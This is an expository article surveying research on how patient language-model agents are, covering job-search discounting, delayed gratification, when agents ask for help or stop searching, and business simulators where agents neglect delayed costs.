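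Such a study would give the same models a survey about everyday patience, choices between sums of money paid on different dates, with the options shown in both orders, and dilemmas from real people, such as whether to finish a degree or take a job now. It would exclude models like Sonnet 4.6 if their choices followed the order of the options, and it would use new wording and amounts so that models are less likely to recognize the questions. It would also give agents tasks where waiting has a downside, such as settling invoices with many customers, to see whether agents with a higher k settle sooner.

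## Searching, waiting and deferring

Agents often have to decide whether to keep looking for something better, wait for a result or put off a decision, but they rarely choose between two dated payments. Economists have long inferred people's patience from how they search, wait and defer, especially from how choosy they are when looking for work, and researchers have now done the same with language models.

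### The lowest wage worth accepting

In 1970 the economist John McCall described a worker who receives one job offer a day. The worker can accept and earn the offered wage every day from then on, or refuse, collect an unemployment benefit for the day, and get a new offer the next day from the same known distribution. Refusing means giving up a day's wage for the chance of a higher one for life, so more patient workers are choosier.

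The best strategy is to accept any offer above a threshold, the reservation wage w*. A wage w for good is worth w + δw + δ²w + …, which adds up to w / (1 − δ). Refusing is worth b today plus δ times the value of tomorrow's choice, when the worker can take the new offer or keep searching. At the threshold, accepting and refusing are worth the same:

w* / (1 − δ) = b + δ × E[max(w, w*)] / (1 − δ)

Here E[max(w, w*)] is the average of the next offer or w*, whichever is larger. Multiplying by 1 − δ gives

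w* = (1 − δ) × b + δ × E[max(w, w*)]

Suppose that every wage from $0 to $100 is equally likely and there is no benefit. The average is then 50 + w*² / 200, and solving for w* gives

w* = 100 × (1 − √(1 − δ²)) / δ

| δ per day | Reservation wage | Average number of offers until one is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $10 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | $27 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | $50 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | $72 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | $87 | 7.6 |

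A worker who discounts at 5% a year has a daily δ of about 0.99987 and would hold out for $98.

To measure patience, researchers run the calculation backwards. They offer an agent many wages, find the lowest one it accepts and solve for δ:

δ = (w* − b) / (E[max(w, w*)] − b)

In the example, an agent that accepts $60 but nothing less has a δ of 60 / 68, or 0.88. If an agent accepts less than the benefit, the formula gives a negative δ, so no discount factor can explain its choices.

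The calculation assumes that offers are free and that searching only takes time. *BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding how many answers to sample from a language model, uses a related rule by the economist Martin Weitzman, with a fixed cost per offer and no discounting. The searcher stops when the expected improvement from one more offer is less than that cost. With one-off payments between $0 and $100 and a cost of $2 per offer, the threshold is $80. An agent with free offers and a δ of 0.976 would have the same threshold, so the threshold alone doesn't show whether an agent is impatient or is counting a cost for each offer.

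### Language models looking for work

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave McCall's problem to eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025: Gemma 3, OLMo 2, three Mistral models, and Microsoft's Phi 4 with two variants trained for reasoning. Each prompt stated the benefit, the mean and spread of the offers, the chance that the process would end in any period, and the current offer. The models had to answer yes or no.

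The researchers framed the same mathematical problem in three ways. In one, the model was an unemployed worker who might die on any day. In another, it was selling a good in a market game that might end. In the third, it owned a dividend-paying asset in a market that might collapse. They added the last two because many models immediately recognised the job version as McCall's problem.

Before estimating δ, Cook and colleagues checked whether the answers had a threshold. For each set of conditions, they compared a model with one acceptance rate below a threshold and another above it to a model with a single rate throughout. They counted a threshold only if the two-rate model described the answers better, acceptance rose at the threshold, and fewer than half of the answers on each side were errors. They then looked for a δ that would make this threshold optimal.

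Gemma 3, the largest of the eight models, had a valid threshold almost every time. Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted nearly everything, and no value of δ was consistent with its choices. Almost every model sometimes accepted offers below the benefit, which means permanently giving up money.

The two reasoning variants of Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary model. The researchers found a matching δ for 68% of Phi 4's valid thresholds, compared with 43% and 44% for the variants. In one set of job-search trials, the variant with additional reinforcement learning made many errors on both sides of its threshold, while Phi 4 made few.

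Average values of δ ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Even for the same model and framing, the estimates typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. The averages are extremely low for daily discount factors. At δ = 0.8, $100 in ten days is worth only $11 today. Cook and colleagues suggest that training for user satisfaction rewards quick, decisive answers and so makes models impatient.

These numbers may not measure time preference, because the prompts told the models to maximise their total income or score. A model that followed this instruction would discount only for the chance that the process ends, so its δ excluding that risk would be 1. A lower estimate could therefore come from a mistake in solving the problem.

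The stated risk alone should have changed the thresholds. In the example with wages up to $100, raising the daily chance of ending from 1% to 5% should lower a perfectly patient agent's threshold from $87 to $72. In the experiment, where thresholds were around $200, an increase of one standard deviation in the risk changed the threshold by less than $2 in seven of the eight models. In the eighth, OLMo 2, it *raised* the threshold by almost $6. The models may not have responded to the risk, though the effect would also be small if the stated risks varied little.

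The average offer mattered much more. Raising it by one standard deviation raised thresholds by $24 to $48. This suggests a simple rule, such as accepting any offer above the average, which can look like varying impatience. Suppose offers follow a normal distribution with a mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $50, and an agent accepts everything above $200. The McCall formula gives the agent a δ of 0.83 if the benefit is $100, 0.50 if it is $180 and 0.20 if it is $195. If the benefit is above $200, no δ fits. The rule involves no discounting, yet the estimates cover the whole range that Cook and colleagues found.

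This explanation fits the reasoning variants best. Their thresholds rose by about $48 with the average offer but only by about $4 with the benefit. Gemma 3's thresholds rose by similar amounts with both ($30 and $26), so it was doing more than comparing each offer with the average.

Framing also changed the results. Compared with the asset version, the job version raised δ by 0.15 to 0.46 in Gemma 3, the two larger Mistral models and one reasoning variant, but lowered it by 0.38 in Phi 4 and 0.52 in OLMo 2. One explanation Cook and colleagues offer is that the job version leads models to draw on the academic literature, which makes most of them more patient.

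Personas with different ages, education and attitudes to risk made little difference, explaining at most 6% of the variation in any model. Control vectors, which alter a model's internal activity, changed Phi 4's estimated patience but not Gemma 3's.

### Different motives, same behaviour

Cook and colleagues could estimate δ because they assumed that the models cared only about income. If an agent's goals are also unknown, its behaviour may not be enough to identify them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves this for attempts to infer an agent's rewards from its actions.

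Their example is someone who can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. Buying is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefits 30, and going home at any point is worth 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks better than going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home now looks better.

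The person's behavior depends on how they deal with this change. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated agent foresees the change and never buys it. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute agent, which sticks to its original plan and exercises.

Someone who buys a membership and then goes home may be the naive agent just described, or may enjoy buying memberships (worth 1), slightly dislike exercise (−1) and get nothing from being fit (0). With the same hyperbolic weights, this second person prefers buying to going home by 1 and going home to exercising by 1, just as the naive agent does. Even if both sometimes made random errors, they would make them equally often.

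The two people need different advice. Without discounting, the first would gain 13 from buying the membership and exercising. The second would do best to buy it and go home, for a total of 1. We couldn't work out which person we were advising just by watching them in this situation, however long we watched.

Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises in nearly every environment where each episode eventually ends. Even if we know how the agent discounts, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the agent's discount function but different behaviour under one that gives the next step a different weight. This is also true of two exponential discount functions with different values of δ, so the problem isn't limited to hyperbolic agents.

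An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by fixing the rewards, as Cook and colleagues tried to do, but only if the agent is pursuing those rewards. If a model accepts a low wage because that seems the more agreeable answer, the experimenter would still estimate a low δ.

### The marshmallow test for agents

In the marshmallow experiments at Stanford, children could have a small treat immediately or a better one if they waited. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted these experiments for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025. At each of 20 steps, the prompt stated how many minutes had passed, and the agent replied either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating scored 1 point and ended the run, while waiting until the end scored 2.

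The researchers varied four things:

- **Company:** the agent either saw what five other agents had chosen or saw only its own history.
- **Age:** the prompt described a child, an adult, a senior or no particular age.
- **Appetite:** the character craved sweets, liked them, felt neutral about them, or had no stated attitude.
- **Self-questioning:** the agent either had to ask itself questions before answering or could choose to.

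This gave 64 combinations and 19,200 runs in total.

Overall, 75.9% of the agents waited to the end, 12.5% ate at the first opportunity and 11.6% ate later. The paper gives 14.8 minutes as the median time before eating, but this can't be a median over all runs, because most agents never ate. The figure matches the restricted mean survival time, which is the average wait, counting agents that never ate as waiting the full period.

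Manakina and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. A survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting after each minute. The hazard is the chance that an agent eats in a given minute if it has waited until then. The researchers estimated how each factor changed the odds of eating, while letting the hazard vary from minute to minute.

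Age had the largest effect. The odds of eating in any minute were 66 times as high for a child as for an adult, and 7.6 times as high for a senior. If an adult had a 1% chance of eating in a particular minute, a child in the same conditions would have a 40% chance. The odds for characters who felt neutral about sweets were 3% of those for characters who craved them.

Seeing other agents made eating only slightly more likely. Of the isolated agents, 76.3% waited to the end, compared with 75.4% of those that could see others. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds of eating by 42%. Of these agents, 74.1% waited, compared with 77.6% of those for whom questions were optional. Manakina and colleagues suggest that thinking about the marshmallow so early may have drawn attention to the temptation.

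With both age and appetite removed from the prompt, almost every agent waited. The failures to wait therefore reflect how the model plays a child with a sweet tooth more than its own default patience. The result without those details isn't very informative either, because waiting doubled the score and didn't keep the agent from doing anything else.

An exponential agent should wait 20 minutes for a doubled reward if its δ is above 0.966 per minute. This threshold falls to 0.933 with ten minutes left and 0.5 with one minute left. Hyperbolic and β-δ agents also have more reason to wait as the reward gets closer. An agent with any of these discount functions should therefore eat at the start or not at all, unless it makes random errors. Almost half of the agents that ate did so after they had begun waiting, which no stable discount function predicts. A single fitted discount rate would not capture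 this behavior, although one model in one task is too little evidence to tell how common it is.

### Waiting to learn more

An agent may also wait because it expects to know more later. Suppose the invoice agent can refer the disputed bill to a debt collector. The referral earns the firm $100 if the customer is stalling, but loses it $80 in future business if the complaint is justified. The two cases are equally likely, and a colleague can find out which is true by tomorrow.

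Acting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = $10 on average. If the agent waits, it will call the collector only if the customer is stalling, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 × δ = $50δ on average. Waiting is better whenever δ is above 0.2. With a δ of 0.9 per day, waiting is worth $45, so the chance to learn before acting adds $35.

Economists call this extra amount the option value of waiting. It depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether the opportunity lasts. If calling the collector by mistake cost only $10, acting now would be worth $45, and the agent would need a δ above 0.9 to wait. If the customer had a 20% chance of disappearing overnight, waiting would be worth only 40δ. An agent that acts immediately may therefore be impatient, but it may also underestimate the possible damage or be too sure that it is right.

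### Putting off a chore

The same delay can be procrastination. When a task takes effort now and brings a benefit later, present bias makes an agent prefer to do it tomorrow, and the next day the agent prefers to put it off again.

Suppose that an agent has four days to reconcile the firm's accounts. The work takes 10 units of effort on the first day, but new entries raise this to 12, 15 and 19 on the following days. The benefit comes after the deadline and is the same in every case. An agent without present bias does the work on the first day. An agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 counts future effort at 70% of its size:

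| Day | Effort today | Effort tomorrow, as seen today | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.4 | Puts it off | Puts it off |
| 2 | 12 | 10.5 | Puts it off | Does it |
| 3 | 15 | 13.3 | Puts it off | – |
| 4 | 19 | – | Has to do it | – |

The naive agent plans each day to do the work tomorrow and ends up spending 19 units. The sophisticated agent knows that on the third day it would put the work off again. On the second day it therefore compares 12 units now with 19 on the last day, which it discounts to 13.3, and does the work. It still puts the work off once, because on the first day it correctly expects to do it on the second.

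An experimenter could distinguish procrastination from waiting to learn by removing the prospect of new information. An agent that waits for a colleague's report should act once the report arrives, and it shouldn't wait if no report is coming. A naive procrastinator would delay in both cases. Doing the task would have to use up something that matters to the agent, such as a limited number of steps, because it is unclear what else would make a task unpleasant for a language model.

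### When agents ask for help

The best time for an agent to ask a person for information depends on what is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, 2026) removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks, then supplied it at a chosen point whether or not the agent had asked. They measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

On short tasks with 6 to 20 actions, agents that were never told the goal succeeded 40% of the time. Learning the goal after a tenth of the task raised this to 78%, close to the 80% they achieved with full instructions. Learning it halfway through raised it only to 44%, because the agents had already done a lot of the wrong work. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly.

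The pattern was weaker on other tasks. On programming tasks, learning the goal after 90% of the work still raised success from 46% to 71%, probably because agents can often rewrite code. On simulated office tasks, it made no clear difference when agents received information about the goal. An agent can therefore wait longer to ask a question when its work is easier to undo.

In another 300 sessions, the agents could decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of them asks at the best time. However, these sessions used the office tasks, where timing had mattered least, so it is uncertain how much harm asking late does.

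Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested newer models on programming and database tasks with three to five gaps each. Agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about a real gap. With full information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks. When they had to find the gaps and ask, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5% and Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, solved 39%. No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks.

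These scores understate how often the agents asked, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that independently resolved each gap 80% of the time would pass only 41% of tasks with four gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex found 14%.

An agent often has to start work to discover what it doesn't know, so asking everything at the start wouldn't solve the problem. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task and ask questions but not explore the database, it found only 11% of the gaps. Putting off a question therefore also has an option value.

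Impatience could explain why an agent asks questions late or not at all, since a question interrupts the work now and saves effort later, but only if the agent has noticed that it is missing information. Trinh and colleagues found both overconfident agents that didn't notice anything missing and agents that recognised their uncertainty but still made mistakes. Present bias could play a part only in the second group.

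In ordinary use, agents sometimes stop to consult people. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which Claude Code, the company's programming agent, paused to ask questions during complex tasks more often than users interrupted it.

### What waiting costs an agent

An agent may also avoid waiting because its software makes it expensive. *The Agent Board* (2026) compares two ways of waiting. An agent can check repeatedly whether an answer has arrived, which requires a new model call each time. Each check also adds to the history that the model has to process at the next one. If a call costs c and each earlier check adds h to it, n checks cost

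n × c + h × n × (n + 1) / 2

The alternative is to stop the agent completely and have other software restart it when the answer comes. This takes two calls (2c), however long the wait.

For example, suppose a person takes eight hours to reply and the agent checks every five minutes, or 96 times. If each check costs 2 cents plus a tenth of a cent for every earlier check, waiting costs $6.48. If the software instead stops the agent and restarts it when the reply arrives, waiting costs 4 cents. When the answer is worth $5, an agent with no time preference might reasonably guess if it has to keep checking, but should wait if it can be stopped and restarted. A researcher who didn't know about the software would think the agent that waited was much more patient.

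Agents can also make fewer checks by predicting how long a job will take. In *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents chose how long to wait before checking on jobs in a simulated computer cluster. They learned from earlier examples in their prompt to choose waits that avoided both unnecessary checks and long delays.

Some failures to wait are simply planning errors. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests models with tools that return their results after a delay. Weaker models often made the next call before the result it depended on had arrived, which spoiled the task. Stronger models recognised the dependency and worked on other tasks while they waited.

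### Searching after the results are useless

Agents can also search for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text, and allowed them eight actions to answer each question. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result was useful, so that asking couldn't influence the agent.

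The agents called the failed results useless 97% to 100% of the time but usually kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Patience can't explain this at any discount factor, because waiting lowered the expected reward. For the three smallest models, answering after five useless results succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time. False beliefs about the value of searching don't fully explain it either, since Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where answering was the better choice by its own estimates.

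To find out what made agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step. They calculated the probability of stopping to answer when every result so far had been useless, then subtracted the probability when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. If agents stop because useless results pile up, the difference should be positive. For the four ordinary open models, it was slightly negative, between −0.02 and −0.11.

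The original prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or any penalty for searching. When the researchers stated the limit, the smaller models mostly answered on their last action, and when they doubled it to sixteen, these models waited until the sixteenth. Telling them about a penalty of 0.05 per search, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, didn't make them stop earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the penalty, but it then answered almost every question regardless of the evidence.

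A rule in the surrounding software that required the agent to answer after five useless results in a row raised average success by 3 to 10 percentage points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without the rule, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

Agents behave similarly on longer research tasks. *SearchAuditor* (2026) found that, in failed runs, eight search agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the mistake that decided the outcome. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that the strongest agents stopped at about the point where further searches no longer brought new evidence. Others kept rephrasing the same query until they reached a limit.

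The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models search more. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found more unnecessary searching in reasoning models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failed source when it used reasoning, and on 11% when it didn't. With reasoning, the model also answered too early when the source was about to recover, so reasoning changed how long it searched without making it better at deciding when to stop.

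Inferring patience from these searches would suggest that most of the agents hardly discount at all. But Cook and colleagues' models, several of them of similar size, looked extremely impatient when they searched for jobs. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat search length as a measure of time preference.

### Misjudging how long things take

A discount function takes a delay as an input, and agents often misjudge delays. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models from four families to predict how long they would take on 68 tasks. The models overestimated by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds.

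*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* repeated this with newer coding agents on 235 tasks, some of which took hours. Claude Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of three and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of seven. The errors were largest for short tasks and mostly disappeared for those lasting several hours. Both models also predicted how long a frontier AI agent and a human expert would take. They expected to be slightly faster than the other agent and three to four times as fast as the human.

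Such errors can make an agent look impatient. Suppose its δ is 0.98 per hour and a useful check takes one hour. The agent should weight the result by 0.98, but if it expects the check to take seven hours, it weights the result by 0.98^7, or about 0.87. It may then skip the check, and a researcher who knows only the true duration would estimate a δ of about 0.87 per hour.

How long an agent works also depends on the software it runs in. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about 30 minutes in OpenAI's Codex, almost regardless of difficulty. Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes in Claude Code and scored 97%, compared with 82% for Sol. Sol took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex, so its early stopping was at least partly due to Codex.

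When the agents had a clock, they almost always reported their elapsed time correctly. Without one, they relied on timestamps in their records, and removing those timestamps doubled the error. An experiment on waiting should therefore give the agent a clock and a reliable estimate of the delay, and vary only the delay.

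## Delayed consequences in long-running tasks

The tasks in the last section made the delay clear to the agent. An agent that runs part of a business for weeks may not be able to tell that a decision has delayed consequences, because the harm from a bad one can show up a month later as one low figure among many. Agents often neglect such harms. They may be discounting them, but they may also have failed to foresee them or to act on what they knew. Making an agent more patient would help only if discounting is the cause.

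### How impatient would the agent have to be?

Suppose the invoice agent can save $50 today by refusing to correct a billing error. The customer responds by cancelling an order 14 days later, which costs the firm $100. Discounting explains the refusal only if

100 × δ^14 < 50

so δ must be below about 0.952 per day. That is extreme impatience, since the same δ would value a result on day 90 at about 1% of its size. For a hyperbolic agent, k would have to be above 1/14, or 0.071. Even the heroin patients in Kirby's study had a k of only 0.025, which values the $100 loss at $74.

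Present bias explains the refusal more easily, because a β below 0.5 is enough even if δ is 1. But neither explanation works if the firm has told the agent to maximise its total profit on day 90 and the agent does so. The $50 and the $100 then both count towards that total, so any discount function gives them the same weight. With δ = 0.952, for example, the $50 saving is worth about 60 cents today and the $100 loss about $1.20, so the agent should still correct the error.

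Rios-Sialer and colleagues distinguish "time horizon", the moment at which outcomes are assessed, from time preference. An agent with a 90-day horizon has no reason to discount within those 90 days unless money is more useful early, for example because the firm is short of cash. An agent that weighed each dollar by its date anyway would be pursuing a different goal from the one it was given.

### Five other explanations

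A discounting agent expects the cancellation, gives it little weight and refuses anyway. Telling it about the loss again should change nothing, but it should become more willing to correct the error if the loss comes sooner. Other causes can produce the same refusal:

| Cause | The invoice agent | Evidence for this cause over discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Not foreseeing the effect | Doesn't expect the cancellation | Its forecast leaves out the loss, and it corrects the error once someone tells it |
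| Not tracing the effect to its own act | Sees the cancellation but blames the economy | It changes its behaviour once it learns why the customer left |
| Forgetting | Learned this from an earlier customer but lost the note | It corrects the error when the note is back in its prompt |
| Choosing step by step | Compares replies only by what they save today | It neglects a cost two steps away as much as a distant one, and chooses differently if it has to simulate what follows |
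| Knowing without acting | Writes that it should correct the error, then refuses | Its own comparison favours correcting the error, even when doing so costs nothing today |

The condition in the last row matters because a present-biased agent also makes good plans and abandons them, but only when a plan's drawbacks come immediately and its benefits come later.

Forgetting is a different problem from the difficulty of a long task, though the two are easily confused. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates three properties: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can process at once, and whether information persists from one session to the next. An agent that can process a lot of text at once can still lose everything between sessions.

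A final score doesn't show why an agent did poorly. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents run a startup for a simulated year, with delayed feedback and early mistakes that compound. To explain a poor result in such a test, researchers also have to examine what the agent expected, wrote down and did.

### A produce wholesaler with delayed penalties

The most detailed evidence comes from SMB Bench, a simulator released in November 2026 in Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes's paper *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. The agent spends 90 days buying produce for a wholesaler, which sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six regular accounts, all restaurants or caterers.

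The agent starts each morning in a new conversation, with a status report and its own notebook. It can search the business records, compare suppliers' offers, place orders and edit the notebook. It can also turn on cover for an account. If the warehouse then can't fill that account's order, the simulator buys the missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

When an agent running a business stocks too little, some of the effects are delayed. Its sales records understate demand, because they leave out shoppers who found nothing to buy. Customers who receive less than they ordered may also order less in later weeks. Holding extra stock prevents this, but it uses cash that the agent may need for other stock.

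Each of six simulated businesses comes in three versions. In the normal version, accounts keep ordering even if deliveries fall short. In the customer-loss version, accounts order less after short deliveries, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce order volume by two-thirds. The supplier-shock version keeps this penalty, and from day 21 the cheapest supplier also delivers late and cancels more often. The agent sees the same information on the first day in all three versions, so it can only discover the penalties from what happens later.

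The simulator grades the agent once, on the change in the value of the business over the quarter. It subtracts an estimate of the orders that lost customers would have placed in the following four weeks, so an agent can't gain by neglecting customers just before the quarter ends.

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each of the 18 tasks, which gave 859 valid runs. They compared the models with three programs that don't use a language model. The simplest is a fixed buying rule that estimates demand from the last 14 days and orders enough to last until a day and a half after the next delivery. A scripted expert follows wholesalers' practices, and a solver plans with full knowledge of the future. The table gives the average profit per quarter for the programs and some of the models. "Changed" quarters are the customer-loss and supplier-shock versions.

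| Buyer | All quarters | Normal | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with perfect foresight | +$16,923 | – | – |
| Scripted expert | +$10,795 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | +$7,749 | +$10,145 | +$6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +$7,703 | +$9,346 | +$6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +$7,275 | +$12,545 | +$4,640 |
| **Fixed buying rule** | +$6,412 | +$10,051 | +$4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +$907 | +$9,401 | −$3,340 |
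| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | +$5,711 | −$9,939 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Only three models in the table beat the fixed rule on average, and none beat it in every run. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched the rule in normal quarters but fell $7,932 behind it in changed ones. It therefore struggles mostly with delayed penalties and failing suppliers rather than everyday buying.

These losses don't show why the agents neglected later costs. Bansal and colleagues also limited the tasks to delayed effects that would seriously hurt a buyer who ignored them, so the results don't indicate how common such losses would be in real businesses.

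### Buying less than their own forecasts

To look for causes, Bansal and colleagues examined the notes and orders of nine models in 485 runs. All nine bought 5% to 42% less produce than the fixed rule did, and runs with smaller purchases tended to have lower earnings.

The agents often bought less stock than they expected to need. In 107 of the 136 cases (78.7%) where an agent had written down a numerical demand forecast for a product, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row and planned to test "a modest increase". It kept ordering too little, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. The sample is small because agents seldom wrote down a number, but in these cases a failure to foresee demand can't explain the understocking.

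Discounting also explains the low orders poorly. Deliveries typically take a day or two, and suppliers often allow 7 or 21 days to pay. Suppose the agent can buy produce for $100 on 21 days' credit and sell it for $130 in two days. With δ = 0.952, the sales are worth about $118 today and the bill about $36. An impatient buyer should therefore be more eager to place this order than a patient one. Present bias doesn't explain the low orders either, because both amounts are in the future and β reduces them by the same proportion.

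The agents may have had a good reason not to order more, such as the risk of waste. To check this, Bansal and colleagues looked at 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written, after a week with many empty shelves, that it should order more. The agents raised their orders in only eight. The researchers then replayed these episodes with the planned orders placed, which increased the value of the business by an amount equal to 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. Since the agents had written down good plans, this is strong evidence that they knew what to do but didn't do it.

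### Losing customers

Cover is closer to the $50 example, since it costs cash now and keeps orders that would otherwise disappear weeks later. The nine models completed 323 quarters in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of these (21.4%), the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. In 12 of those 69 (3.7% of all 323), it also extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings of writing that note.

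These figures make the agents look somewhat worse than they were, because some had protected their customers before there was anything to notice. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had full cover in both the normal and the customer-loss quarters, so it had taken later costs into account. Notes are also an incomplete record of what led to a decision.

Still, many agents either missed the connection or found it too late. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on cover until day 71. Grok 4.7 wrote in both the normal and customer-loss versions of one business that cover would stay off "until demand destruction is observed". This was harmless in the normal version, but in the customer-loss version, orders from its unprotected accounts fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual level. On the last day, its notes still listed the customers' sensitivity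 as unverified, which suggests that it was unsure the loss existed rather than aware of the loss and discounting it.

One run shows that an agent can work out the connection from the available records. Gemini 4 Argon covered two accounts on day 2. On day 10 it compared them with the other four, whose orders had roughly halved, and covered those four the same morning.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether agents learned to protect customers as the quarter went on. They measured how much cover increased between days 14 and 88 in customer-loss quarters, then subtracted the increase in the same model's normal quarters. Claude Fable 5.2 had the largest difference, at 20 percentage points, but its 95% interval ran from −4 to 44. None of the 15 models with this data had an interval entirely above zero. Cover also rose in some normal quarters, so an increase in cover during a run doesn't by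 itself show that the agent learned from losing customers.

Forgetting made some runs worse. The simulator refused any note longer than 4,000 bytes and told the agent to split it. Gemini 4 Argon often tried to rewrite its whole notebook at once, and it recovered on the same day from only 44% of its 1,949 refused notes, while the other models recovered from at least 91% of theirs. In 15 of its 54 runs, Argon went 40 or more days in a row without saving anything, and it earned far less than usual in those runs.

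Discounting remains possible where an agent understood the loss and still left cover off. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never extended cover to all accounts within three days. Cover costs money at once, so impatience could contribute. A shortage of cash could too, as could the failure to act that also left shelves empty. Testing for impatience would require changing how quickly customers react while keeping the total loss the same, which the three versions of SMB Bench don't do. (Bansal and colleagues also used these runs to train a smaller model, an experiment that belongs to the next section.)

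### Foreseeing a problem and responding to it

Forecasts can separate poor foresight from discounting, because discounting changes how much an agent cares about an outcome but not what it expects to happen. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a simulated software company for 500 days and forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller forecast errors than three models that later went bankrupt in every run. Of the 16 models, only these two and GPT-5.6 Sol finished their best runs with more than the $1 million they started with.

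The comparison covers five models, and the better forecasters may have been more capable overall. Delay also can't be the only difficulty, because every model tested in a shortened 50-day simulation still finished below its starting cash. But investments have less time to pay off in 50 days, so bad decisions may not explain all of that shortfall.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measures separately whether agents notice a change in conditions and whether they respond to it. The agents order stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks while hidden conditions, such as port congestion and demand, change. Sea freight costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 per unit and takes one. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20. With each order, the agent has to write down what it thinks is happening.

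The skill score compares an agent's costs with those of two programs. A simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs scores 0, and a statistical program that sees the same weekly information as the agent scores 1. In one run the rule's costs were $9,101, the program's averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5's were $8,539, so its score was

(9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26

The program has one advantage, as it knows the true probability of each change while the models get only a description.

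All four models identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problems began. Yet their average scores were 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have scored higher by following the rule of ignoring every warning. Since all four detected problems about equally well, the differences in score must come mainly from how they responded.

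Some responses to supply disruptions were too weak and others too strong. During a long port blockage, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped ordering by sea because it counted 104 units in transit as available, although many were stuck behind congestion it had already identified. It ended the run with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates for four weeks, flying in goods and ordering 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week. Impatience might lead an agent to spend too little on protection, but not to spend this much now to avoid a later shortage.

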